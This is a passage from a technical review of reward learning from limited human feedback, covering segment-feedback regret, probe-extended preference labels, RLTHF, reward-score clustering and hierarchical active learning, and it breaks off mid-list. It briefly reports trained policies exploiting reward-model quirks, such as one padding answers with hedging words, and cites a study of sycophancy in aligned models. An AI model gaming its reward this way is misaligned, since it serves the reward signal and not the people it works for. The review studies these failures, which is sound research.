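Shorter segments make it easier to find the step that mattered but require more labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically by dividing every attempt of H steps into m equal segments and studying how m affects regret.

Regret is the reward an agent misses while learning. If the best policy earns 34 per attempt and the agent earns 30, 32 and 34 in its first three attempts, its regret is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6.

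In the first kind of feedback, the evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs up depends on the segment's total reward:

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−total reward))

The bound on regret then contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With 100 steps and an r_max of 0.5, this factor is about 72 billion for one segment per attempt, 12 for ten segments and 1.3 for a hundred. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case.

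Long segments can have extreme totals, which the evaluator's answers hardly distinguish. A segment worth 10 gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time, and one worth 9 gets it 99.988% of the time. Segments worth 1 and 0.9 are much easier to tell apart, because they get a thumbs up 73% and 71% of the time.

In the second kind of feedback, the evaluator reports the segment's total reward with random noise. The number of segments then makes almost no difference to regret. More segments give more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out when estimating the total for a whole attempt.

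Small simulations agreed with both results. As the number of segments rose, regret fell rapidly with thumbs but barely changed with totals. The simulated worlds had only nine states for thumbs and three for totals. Du and colleagues kept the second world so small because their algorithms for totals need a lot of computation. Their analysis also treats every state separately, so it covers only worlds with a finite number of states.

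*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to large or continuous sets of states. Both results still hold if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the chances of moving from one state to another are also linear in those features. Reacher's reward is such a sum, with the distance and the squared torques as its features.

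Regret counts attempts, not the evaluator's work, and more segments mean more labels per attempt. For thumbs, the lower bound that Liu and colleagues prove is proportional to exp(H × r_max / 2m) × √(Km) over K attempts. If this bound reflects the true difficulty, reaching a given average regret takes a number of labels proportional to

m² × exp(H × r_max / m)

With 100 steps and an r_max of 0.5, this bound is smallest with 25 segments of four steps each. Labelling every step would take about 3.6 times as many labels, and a single label per attempt would be impractical. These figures are rough because they come from a worst-case bound, but they suggest that labelling short segments can take fewer labels than labelling single states.

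Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each attempt after seeing it. Under the usual method of analysis, their guarantee was best with equal segments, but this doesn't prove that choosing the cuts this way never helps.

The theory's assumptions exclude much of what makes group labels risky. The features must be known in advance and include everything that matters, such as the tilt of the glass, so the theory doesn't cover a reward model that learns its own embedding.

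In this theory, a thumbs up depends on the segment's total reward, not on its worst state. With the rewards from the earlier glass example, a segment with 49 steps on target at 3.4 each and one spill at −6.1 totals 160.5, so a thumbs up is practically certain. The results therefore don't carry over to evaluators who follow RLSF's worst-member rule.

Regret also measures only the reward of whole attempts. If two states always occur together, moving 5 points of predicted reward from one to the other doesn't change any attempt's total, so it adds no regret. An agent can therefore have low regret even though its learned reward is wrong for both states.

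## Extending a few human labels to many language-model responses

RLSF copies one label to every state in a segment. With language models, a program can extend a person's judgements of a few hundred pairs of responses to tens of thousands of pairs that nobody reads. The person judges pairs individually, not clusters, but the method relies on the same assumption as cluster ranking, that items close together in an embedding deserve the same judgement.

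Galatolo and Beloucif designed their method for communities that have preferences outside the mainstream and can provide only a few labels. A large language model could judge the responses cheaply instead, but its judgments might reflect its own preferences rather than the community's.

### From 500 pairs to 50,000

The method works like this:

1. People mark the better response in up to 500 pairs.
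2. A language model processes each response together with its prompt. The program records the activations at the end of the response, from layers near the middle of the network.
3. The program fits a linear probe, which learns to tell the activations of preferred responses from those of rejected ones.
4. The probe scores both responses in each of up to 50,000 new pairs, and the program labels the higher-scoring one as better.
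5. Ordinary preference training adapts the language model to these labels.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and the constant is 0. Response A has activations of 2 and 1, so its total is 1.1, which converts to 0.75. Response B has activations of 1 and 2, so its total is −0.2, which converts to 0.45. The program labels A as better because its number is higher.

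This can work only if better and worse responses have different activations. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the two groups' activations mostly overlap but have clearly different averages, even in models without any preference training. When they shuffled the labels, the averages coincided. Memorised labels don't explain the result, because Llama 2 came out four months before the Nectar dataset and a probe on its activations still picked the preferred response 78% of the time.

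They also report that the averages lie 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations apart, a very large effect. If this were the gap on a single measurement, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify at least 90% of responses correctly, but the probes did much worse. The figure probably adds up small differences across many activations, so it is a poor guide to any one response.

### How many of the new labels are right?

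Galatolo and Beloucif tested the probes on three standard datasets. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between responses, based on how helpful and harmless the responses are. GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback and Nectar, so accuracy on those datasets means agreement with another AI system. The table also shows how often language models agreed with the labels when asked directly which response was better.

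| Dataset | Linear probe | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57–62% | 47–51% |
| UltraFeedback | 60–63% | 50–71% |
| Nectar | 75–80% | 50–90% |

When asked directly, the smallest models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, although a probe could find some of the preferences in their activations. The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, beat the probes on UltraFeedback and Nectar by answering directly. Probes are therefore most useful with small models, or where a large model's judgement doesn't match people's.

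Galatolo and Beloucif argue that their probe's 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF is close to the best possible, because two people agree on only about 63% of its pairs. That is true if people agree completely on some pairs and guess on the rest. But if all pairs are equally hard, 63% agreement implies that each person picks the better response about 75% of the time, so a perfect probe would match about 75% of the labels. The real ceiling could be anywhere between 63% and 75%, so the probe may be well below it.

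At 60% accuracy, 20,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong. Like the errors from a cluster's label, these errors may all be biased in the same direction instead of cancelling out. On Nectar, the mistakes tended to involve pairs whose responses differed in length. This would happen if the probe had partly learned to judge length, though Galatolo and Beloucif attribute it to the dataset. On the other two datasets, the mistakes were concentrated in pairs of similar length.

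The wrong labels are also hard to find. Discarding the pairs the probe was least certain about barely improved the accuracy of the remaining labels, and its most confident mistakes showed no consistent pattern.

The probe was 5 to 15 points less accurate at classifying a single response as preferred or rejected than at comparing two responses. One likely reason is that the activations also reflect the prompt. If a prompt raises both responses' scores by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change, but a fixed cut-off may classify both as preferred.

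Comparing scores across prompts is a problem for methods that label responses individually. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a reward threshold to label responses that no person has judged. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by subtracting each pair's average score from both scores in the pair. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 7 and 5, and those to another score 2 and 0. A threshold of 4 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. After subtracting the averages, each pair scores 1 and −1.

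### How much human work does this save?

To test whether extending the labels helps, Galatolo and Beloucif compared two methods that started from the same 500 labels from HH-RLHF. One trained the language model directly on those 500 labelled pairs. The other used them to fit a probe, then trained the language model on 50,000 pairs labelled by the probe. A separate language model judged the results on 500 prompts, with ties allowed.

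| Model | Probe labels won | Direct training won | Lead of probe labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | −2.8 |

The probe labels did better for four of the five models, although the lead for Gemma was two prompts out of 500. Extending the labels clearly helped the largest model and probably helped the 3B one.

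Galatolo and Beloucif then increased the number of labels for direct training while keeping the probe at 500. With 1,000 labels, direct training did worse than the probe for every model except Gemma. With 2,500, it did better for all five. So for this dataset and training method, a probe with 500 labels usually matched direct training with somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. This two- to fivefold reduction is useful but far below the hundredfold reduction they mention in their conclusion. They consider the measured reduction a conservative estimate because the training method, DPO, is the most sensitive to wrong labels.

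### Training on wrong labels

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Let g be how much more training has raised the log probability of the response labelled better than that of the other response. DPO minimises

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−βg))]

where β is a constant. Widening the gap g always lowers this loss, so DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart even when the label is wrong. IPO, a related method, minimises (g − 1/(2β))² instead. With the β of 0.1 that Galatolo and Beloucif used, IPO aims for a gap of 5 and then stops. This should limit the damage from each wrong label.

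Their results give good reason to doubt their conclusion that IPO is the most robust of the four methods. For five models and three datasets, they compared training on probe labels with training on the original labels or on random ones. The table counts the comparisons in which the model trained on probe labels won more often than it lost. CPO, like IPO, learns from pairs of responses, while KTO treats each response separately as good or bad.

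| Training method | Beat original labels | Beat random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| CPO | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| KTO | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

With IPO, the probe labels often gave better results than the original labels but usually gave worse results than random ones. Random labels contain no information about what people want, and their effects largely cancel out, so they should leave a model roughly unchanged. If they give the best result, IPO was probably making many of these models worse, and more so when the labels were consistent. Better results with probe labels than with the original labels are then weak evidence that IPO tolerates errors. The results for the other three methods make more sense, because probe labels are better than random ones and worse than the full set of originals.

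Four people also judged 250 pairs of responses from three of the trained models. They broadly agreed with the automatic judge about DPO but not about IPO. For Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO, they preferred the probe-labelled model 76% of the time and the original-labelled model 19% of the time. The automatic judge preferred the probe-labelled model 34% of the time and the original-labelled model 45% of the time. The 250 pairs covered six comparisons, about 40 each, which is too few to settle which judge was right.

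Label smoothing is a simpler defence, and works much like the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used. A smoothing value of 0.4 means that training treats every label as having a 40% chance of being wrong. On the smallest model, this cut DPO's loss rate against the original labels from 63% to 33%. Ties rose from 20% to 43% and wins only from 17% to 25%, so smoothing mainly kept the wrong labels from doing harm.

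### When alignment training hides a distinction

The errors described so far occur when the probe puts responses on the wrong side of its boundary. A more basic problem arises if responses that a person would judge very differently have similar embeddings.

Galatolo and Beloucif found signs of this in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries that also records each person's background. They compared language models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. On the standard datasets, alignment moved the averages of preferred and rejected responses up to 40% further apart. On PRISM, the averages were distinct before alignment but much closer together or indistinguishable afterwards.

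A plausible explanation is that alignment rewards a model only for keeping the distinctions in its own training labels. Suppose someone asks how to write to a grieving neighbour, and one draft follows a local mourning custom while the other breaks it, a great difference to a reader from that community. If both drafts have the same politeness label in the alignment data, the model's activations for them may become nearly identical. A probe would then give them nearly the same score, however many labels the community provided, just as a robot's reward model cannot penalise a spill if its input doesn't include the glass.

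This finding matters for group labels because an embedding can make a cluster look uniform by discarding the differences between its members. The evidence is still limited, because Galatolo and Beloucif show that the averages moved closer together but don't report how much a probe's accuracy on PRISM fell. On Nectar, alignment moved the averages apart but raised probe accuracy by less than 2 points, so the distance between averages is a poor measure of what a probe can recover. The distinctions in PRISM may still be present but harder to find.

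Alignment can also strengthen a distinction in a model's activations. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined cases where a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, led a model to change its answer. Before alignment, activations differed only slightly between prompts where the aligned model would later give in to the hint and prompts where it would resist. Alignment amplified the relevant direction in the activations three- to fivefold. An embedding may therefore suit one judgement and not another, depending on what its model learned, so it has to be tested for each one.

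One remedy is to fit the probe to activations from before preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif used their method to extend 500 labels from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa to about 27,000 pairs. They compared the resulting models with models trained on all the group's available labels. In six of eight cases, the model trained on the probe's labels gave responses closer to those the group had preferred. However, they measured closeness with a general-purpose text embedding, so the test would miss anything important to the group that the embedding also fails to capture.

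### Sending suspicious labels to people

The probe labels 50,000 pairs, and nobody checks the labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, starts with labels from a language model and then has people review those that look wrong.

GPT-4o first chooses the better response in every pair according to written criteria, and the program fits a reward model to these choices. For each pair, the program subtracts the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o rejected from its score for the one GPT-4o chose. A gap of 8 means the scores strongly favour the chosen response, and a gap of −6 means they strongly favour the rejected one. Negative gaps arise because the reward model tends to learn GPT-4o's usual pattern, such as preferring the more accurate summary, and to give the rejected response the higher score in the few pairs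 where GPT-4o departed from that pattern.

The program sorts all pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and plots the gaps as a curve. The curve drops steeply until a point called the elbow, flattens out, and then drops steeply again after a point called the knee. Correct labels are most common before the elbow, and wrong ones become more common after the knee.

If the elbow is at a gap of 5, the program reverses the labels of all pairs below −5 without asking anyone. People then label pairs starting from that point, where the reward model disagrees less strongly with GPT-4o. The next reward model learns from these human labels and from the pairs that look reliable. The program leaves out pairs near the knee and includes each human label four times. Then the cycle repeats.

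Repeating the human labels matters because there can easily be too few of them to change the reward model. In one test, Xu and colleagues took a quarter of the pairs in HH-RLHF and added human labels for 4% of that quarter in each of five rounds. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the team neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%). Similarly, in the spilt-glass example, 100 wrong comparisons outweighed ten correct ones.

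### What the 6% figure means

Xu and colleagues report that RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6% of the human effort on HH-RLHF and 7% on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model after targeted labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| New reward model, trained on the whole relabelled dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |

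RLTHF took its human labels from a random quarter of each dataset, and the final reward model then labelled the other three quarters. The 6% of pairs that people labelled is therefore 24% of that quarter. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so people would have to label about 9,700 of them, nearly 20 times as many as Galatolo and Beloucif needed. On HH-RLHF, each targeted label raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair.

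Xu and colleagues used human labels from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones during the experiment. They first trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then treated the reversed labels as the correct human answers.

Their reason was that both datasets contain many mistakes. Some evidence supports this. A language model trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels beat its starting version 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. But the change also made the test easier, because every remaining label agreed with what some reward model had been able to learn, and another reward model should find such labels easier to predict. An accuracy of 90% on these labels therefore does not mean 90% agreement with the people who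 gave the answers.

Language models trained on RLTHF's labels also did slightly better than those trained on the full set of altered human labels. On HH-RLHF, they beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for models trained on the altered human labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of noisy pairs. The AI system Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses, so these win rates are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

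### Which errors can RLTHF miss?

The selection picks labels that contradict the reward model, so it works well when GPT-4o makes occasional mistakes but badly when GPT-4o makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose a company wants its support assistant never to promise a refund, but GPT-4o always labels replies that promise one as better because they sound more helpful. The reward model will learn to score those replies higher, so the wrongly labelled pairs will have large positive gaps and be among those the program treats as most reliable. The same can happen with an isolated mistake if the reward model memorises it.

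Xu and colleagues check for this by having users look at a sample of the trusted pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. Users can tell from such a small sample if GPT-4o has misunderstood the whole task, but they can easily miss a mistake about one rare kind of reply.

The automatic reversals carry the opposite risk. GPT-4o might usually prefer detailed answers but correctly reject one that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the reward model has learned only that detail is good, this pair could have a strongly negative gap. The program would then reverse a correct label without any person seeing the pair.

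The experiments likely understate this problem. Reward models tend to contradict human judgements that go against the usual pattern, and Xu and colleagues had already reversed the human labels that their reward model contradicted. If an unusual judgement was right but had been reversed, RLTHF's mistake would match the reversed label and be counted as a success.

### Equal responses with unequal scores

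All these methods pick the better of two responses, but often neither is better. For example, a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 has several correct answers, since the tournament includes singles and doubles. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how a popular reward model, Skywork V1, scored some of the possible answers. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won. Jack Sock, who hadn't won, got −18.8, a higher score than Farah's.

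Such differences affect training because a common algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses are equally good, the policy still moves towards whatever the reward model happens to score higher, such as a particular style.

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore put responses with similar scores into clusters and give all members the same reward. This turns the usual order around, because the reward model scores each response separately and the grouping comes afterwards. The rule has four steps:

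1. The reward model scores each response four more times, with a random 2% of its units switched off each time. The spread of these scores shows how uncertain the reward is.
2. For each pair of responses, the program calculates the probability that their true scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, assuming that the uncertainty follows a bell curve.
3. It merges responses into clusters, but only if this probability exceeds a threshold p* for every pair in the cluster.
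4. It ranks the clusters by average score and uses the rank as the reward.

For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. Suppose each Wimbledon score has a standard deviation of 2. Djokovic (−1.3), Barbora Strýcová (−1.7) and Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2) then form one cluster. Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4), Sock (−18.8), Farah (−19.3) and Martina Hingis (−21.9) form another. Hsieh and Cabal are close enough to share a cluster, but Djokovic and Cabal are not, so the rule does not merge the two clusters.

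The three winners in the upper cluster now get the same reward, as they should. But the lower cluster contains two winners and two wrong answers. Cabal used to score above both wrong answers and now scores the same as them.

### What clustering the scores gains and loses

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the rule on four reward models, using questions with several correct answers. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores clearly higher than a wrong one. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs that get nearly the same score. Accuracy, a much stricter measure, is the share of questions for which every correct answer scores above every wrong one. All figures are percentages, given before and after clustering.

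| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The average of discriminative ability and specificity rose for all four, which Viswanathan and colleagues take as the main success. That average treats both kinds of error as equally serious, but giving a good and a dangerous answer the same reward could do much more harm than giving two good answers slightly different rewards. Accuracy fell sharply because one wrong answer in the same cluster as a correct one is enough to fail the question.

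Clustering did help in training. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on two kinds of comparison. In 80% of the comparisons, the better response followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with more hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with these words and got worse at the task. A policy trained on the clustered scores hedged less and kept its performance.

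They also trained a language model with each of the four reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction-following. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they found no significant change in the other 14. With only three runs per setting, even a serious failure can be classed as no significant change. On one mathematics test with Skywork V2, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one clustered run collapsed. Some runs trained on raw scores collapsed in the same way, so clustering may not have been the cause. All the experiments started from the same language model.

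The rule also needs a little human judgement. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* using 13 handwritten prompts, after marking which responses to each were equally good. The right Δ depends on the scale of the reward model, so it ranged from 0.08 for ArmoRM to 10 for the Skywork models. If Δ is too large, the rule merges responses that people would want to keep apart.

Clustering the scores can't repair a reward model that has learned the wrong thing. If a spilt glass gets the same score as a success, both will end up with the same reward. If the reward model has correctly learned a small penalty for the spill, clustering may remove it, because clustering depends only on the size of a difference, not on whether the difference matters.

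## Judging a few members before labelling the whole cluster

To catch a wrong label before the reward model learns from it, a person can judge a few randomly chosen members of a cluster individually and apply the group label only if those members deserve it. This check works well for finding badly mixed clusters, but a small sample will usually miss a single bad member, such as one where a glass is spilt.

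### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a person has circled 500 robot states as "on target". A program picks 20 of them at random, the person looks at each, and all 20 are on target. If a share p of the cluster were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Up to 14% of the cluster, or about 70 states, could therefore still have the wrong label. The formula treats the draws as independent, but drawing 20 different states from only 500 gives slightly more information, so the exact bound is 68 states.

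Larger samples lower the bound slowly:

| Random members judged, all correct | Time at 3 seconds each | 95% upper bound on error rate | Wrong states out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 minute | 14% | 70 |
| 59 | 3 minutes | 5% | 25 |
| 149 | 7 minutes | 2% | 10 |
| 299 | 15 minutes | 1% | 5 |

Judging all 500 states would take 25 minutes.

The last row also shows that rare outliers are hard to find. If 1% of states are outliers, a person needs 299 judgements for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In a cluster of 500 with five outliers, 225 judgements are enough because no state is judged twice, but that is still 45% of the cluster. If the only outlier is one spill among 100 states, the chance of finding it equals the share of states judged, so 20 judgements give a 20% chance and 95 give a 95% chance.

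These bounds hold only for random samples. In CLRVis, the person can hover over any point on the map to see the state, but they may choose points mostly from the middle of a cluster and miss its edge. The person must also be able to recognise a wrong member. If the pictures don't show the glass, for example, the person can't tell whether it spilled, even after looking at twenty of them.

Checking several clusters weakens the conclusion further. With five clusters and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 23%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a 99% bound for each cluster, and 20 clean judgements then rule out only error rates above 21%.

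If one of the 20 members is wrong, the 95% bound rises to 22%, or 108 states. The person could throw the cluster away, but it may contain a large pure part worth keeping.

### Splitting mixed clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, developed a procedure that searches for the pure parts. Active learning means that a program chooses which items a person labels. Their version works like this:

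1. A program arranges the unlabelled items in a tree of nested clusters and starts with the whole collection as one cluster.
2. It draws random members from the current clusters, and a person labels each one.
3. For every branch that contains a labelled item, the program estimates the share of each label and puts a confidence interval around it.
4. If dividing a cluster into its branches would lower the estimated number of errors, the program divides it.
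5. When the labelling budget runs out, every item gets the most common label among the judged members of its cluster.

Suppose a cluster contains 80 good states and 20 bad ones. Labelling them all good leaves 20 errors. If one branch holds 75 of the good states and the other holds the remaining 5 along with all 20 bad ones, labelling the first branch good and the second bad leaves only 5 errors.

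When a cluster splits, every judgement already made can be reused. A random member of the large cluster is also a random member of whichever branch it falls into, so its judgement counts towards the estimates for both the cluster and the branch.

To avoid splitting a cluster on too little evidence, the program first requires an admissible label for it. A label is admissible if, given the confidence intervals, it would cause at most twice as many errors as any other label. With two possible labels, the lower bound on the label's share must exceed one third. Three matching judgements are enough with one-sided 95% bounds, because the lower bound is then 0.05^(1/3), or about 0.37. This is a low bar, but when the program decides whether to split, it also counts any branch without an admissible label as entirely wrong.

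### What the guarantee covers

Dasgupta and Hsu prove that the procedure works if the tree contains a good division, even though the program doesn't know which one it is. Let the division have M clusters, and let e be the share of items that would get the wrong label if every cluster received its majority label. For any tolerance η at least as large as e, the procedure's own error rate is, with high probability, at most

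3e + η

This takes a number of judgements roughly proportional to M/η, multiplied by a factor that grows with the depth of the clusters in the tree. That number doesn't depend on the size of the collection, so the method can save many judgements when the collection is large. If e and η are both 1%, at most 4% of the labels are wrong.

The theorem assumes that the program samples clusters in proportion to their size and that each answer is the item's true label. It also assumes a fixed set of labels, whereas rewards are continuous. For a robot arm, the person could label states as "far", "halfway" and "on target", then rank those three labels once.

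A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds only the overall share of wrong labels. In the earlier example, the spill was one of 300 states, or 0.33%, so labelling it a success is well within a 4% allowance. Ruling out even one error would require an η below 1/300. M/η would then exceed the number of states, so the theorem would not guarantee any saving.

Dasgupta and Hsu also describe a faster version that asks more often about clusters that are large and look mixed. In an idealised example, its error falls in proportion to 1/n² after n judgements, compared with 1/n for random sampling. But it can do worse than random sampling when it concentrates on a cluster that no split can improve. For example, if two equally large clusters have error rates of 5% and 50%, the program asks about ten times as often in the second, even when only the first can be improved and a split would make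 it pure. Dasgupta and Hsu show that the result is still at most about twice as bad as a good division, apart from sampling error.

The cluster with the spill resembles the purer cluster in this example. Once a few of its members have been judged free of problems, the program takes most of its samples from other clusters. This is a sensible way to reduce the average error, but it doesn't help if the spill is the one error that matters.

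### Results on digits and rare classes

Dasgupta and Hsu tested the procedure on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 400 judgements, it divided the images into about 50 clusters and mislabelled roughly 12% of the images, or about 1,200. Each judgement produced 25 labels on average.

A classifier trained on these labels initially did better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. After a little over 2,000 judgements, it fell behind one trained using margin-based sampling, a common form of active learning that selects the items closest to the classifier's current boundary for labelling. By then, the cluster method was mostly sampling from groups of easily confused digits, such as 3, 5 and 8.

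Margin-based sampling can overlook small groups of outliers. Dasgupta and Hsu give an example with four groups of points on a line, two large groups at the ends and two small ones between them. The first random sample may miss one of the small groups. The classifier then confidently assigns that whole group the wrong label, so the program never requests labels from it, however many queries remain. The same can happen with the ensemble of Kompatscher and colleagues. Random sampling within clusters keeps some chance of finding the mistake.

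The procedure can also find rare items if they lie in clusters of their own. In a dataset of 43,500 records from seven classes, the rarest class made up 0.014%, or about six records. Finding at least one record of every class took more than 8,000 judgements on average when records were chosen at random, but 880 with the cluster method. The procedure would not help find an outlier that looks like its neighbours.

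The tree also has to group items that would get the same judgement. When Dasgupta and Hsu sorted newsgroup messages, raw word counts gave poor clusters. Scaling the counts or describing each message by its topics gave better ones.

### How often neighbours disagree

Dasgupta and Hsu's guarantee depends on the tree containing a good division, and it is hard to know in advance whether it does. Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013), in *PLAL*, instead analyse how often near neighbours have different labels. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives the full procedure.

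A program divides the space of states into boxes by halving one coordinate at a time. In each box, the person judges a set number of members. If they all get the same label, the program applies it to the rest of the box. If any labels differ, the program halves the box and repeats the test. If a box has too few members for the test, the person labels all of them.

After k halvings, the number of judgements per box is

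q = (2k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of wrong labels that the person will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With both at 5%, the test takes 60 judgements for the whole collection, 88 for each box after one halving and 199 after five, though judgements from larger boxes carry over. The number rises because every additional box is another chance for a misleading sample.

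Urner proves that at least a share 1 − ε of the labels will then be correct, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds however the labels are arranged. What depends on the arrangement is the cost. Let φ be a bound on the share of states that have a differently labelled state close enough to fall into the same box. For m states, the expected number of judgements is at most

q × 2^k + φ × m

for any number of halvings k. The first term covers the tests in up to 2^k boxes, and the second covers states in boxes that are still mixed.

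Suppose there are 100,000 states. After six halvings there are 64 boxes with about 226 judgements each, or about 14,500 judgements in total. If φ is 2%, the bound is 16,500 judgements, about a sixth of the number of states. If φ is 30%, the bound is 44,500.

Describing each state with more numbers steeply increases the number of judgements needed. If φ shrinks in proportion to distance, and we leave out constants and logarithms, the bound for these 100,000 states is about 5,800 judgements with two numbers per state and 46,000 with ten, as in *Reacher*. Those ten numbers can be computed from six independent ones (two joint angles, two speeds and two target coordinates), and a bound based on those six would be about 30,000. Urner expects other ways of dividing the space to benefit when states can be described by fewer independent numbers.

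A rare spill hardly changes φ, so it adds little labelling work. But mislabelled spills can also fit easily within the 5% of labels that are allowed to be wrong.

The test treats every answer as correct, so one wrong answer can split a pure box. *Hierarchical Label Queries with Data-Dependent Partitions* (2015) extends the theory to slightly noisy labels and to clusters that a program builds from the data.

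### Cleaning a cluster by eye

Someone who judges 20 states from a cluster of 500 doesn't see the other 480. They could instead look over the whole cluster and remove whatever doesn't belong, as in the interface of Kompatscher and colleagues and the two earlier image-labelling tools.

Beil and Theissler designed one of these tools, *Cluster-clean-label* (2020), for experts such as doctors and engineers, who have little time for labelling. Zhang and colleagues describe it as using an algorithm to propose the clusters. In the other tool, by Grimmeisen and Theissler, the person draws the clusters with a lasso and a model recommends a label for each.

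Cleaning is much more likely than a random sample to catch a rare outlier that is easy to see. Suppose one picture in a cluster of 100 shows a spilt glass, and a person scanning the whole cluster notices it 80% of the time. A random sample of 20 would include that picture only 20% of the time. But cleaning gives no estimate of how many errors remain, and people may scan less carefully as the session goes on. The two checks work well together if the person cleans the cluster first and a program then picks 20 of the remaining members at random for a closer look. The bounds in the table apply to the cleaned cluster.

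### Should a person or a program choose?

In active learning, the program chooses which items the person labels. *Scalable Class-Centric Visual Interactive Labeling* (2025) notes that this can become monotonous and frustrating for the person. In visual interactive labelling, the person sees the whole collection on a map and chooses what to label.

In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues compared labelling by 16 participants with 16 active learning strategies. The task was to train a classifier on handwritten digits, using two, five or ten digits and 100 images of each. Participants clicked on points on a map, and the program revealed the image and filled in its true label. Five kinds of classifier learned from the labels, and the researchers averaged their accuracy.

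After 20 labels, accuracy with two digits was 96% when people chose the images and 85% when active learning chose them. With ten digits, it was 42% and 35%. People probably did better because they could quickly find examples of every digit, whereas active learning starts with no labels to guide its choices. On the two harder tasks, active learning was no better than choosing at random. People's choices could also have been much better. A program that tried every remaining image and always picked the most useful one reached 70% with ten digits.

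These results support letting people explore a map, as CLRVis does, but only where the map separates the classes well. Bernard and colleagues make the same qualification. On the harder tasks, their participants also varied more than the active learning strategies did, so some people chose badly.

The accuracies are weak evidence about group labels, because participants labelled one image at a time and the program supplied every label. Bernard and colleagues designed a separate test of group labelling, in which participants had five minutes to label as many images as possible, either singly or in lassoed groups after removing the misfits. The design is good because it measures both the number of labels and the accuracy of the resulting classifier. Bernard and colleagues also cite an earlier study of group labelling by Möhrmann and colleagues, in which accuracy stayed about the same, with a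 slight tendency to fall.

### Clusters that only decide where to ask

Another way to avoid wrong group labels is not to label groups. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, use clusters only to spread questions across different kinds of state. Their robot already has a reward for its task, but that reward does not account for harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. The robot learns a penalty for these from a person's judgements of single actions.

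Each round of questions goes like this:

1. A program groups the states with k-means, using the features that should predict side effects.
2. It gives each cluster a weight according to how far the last answers there differed from what the robot had expected.
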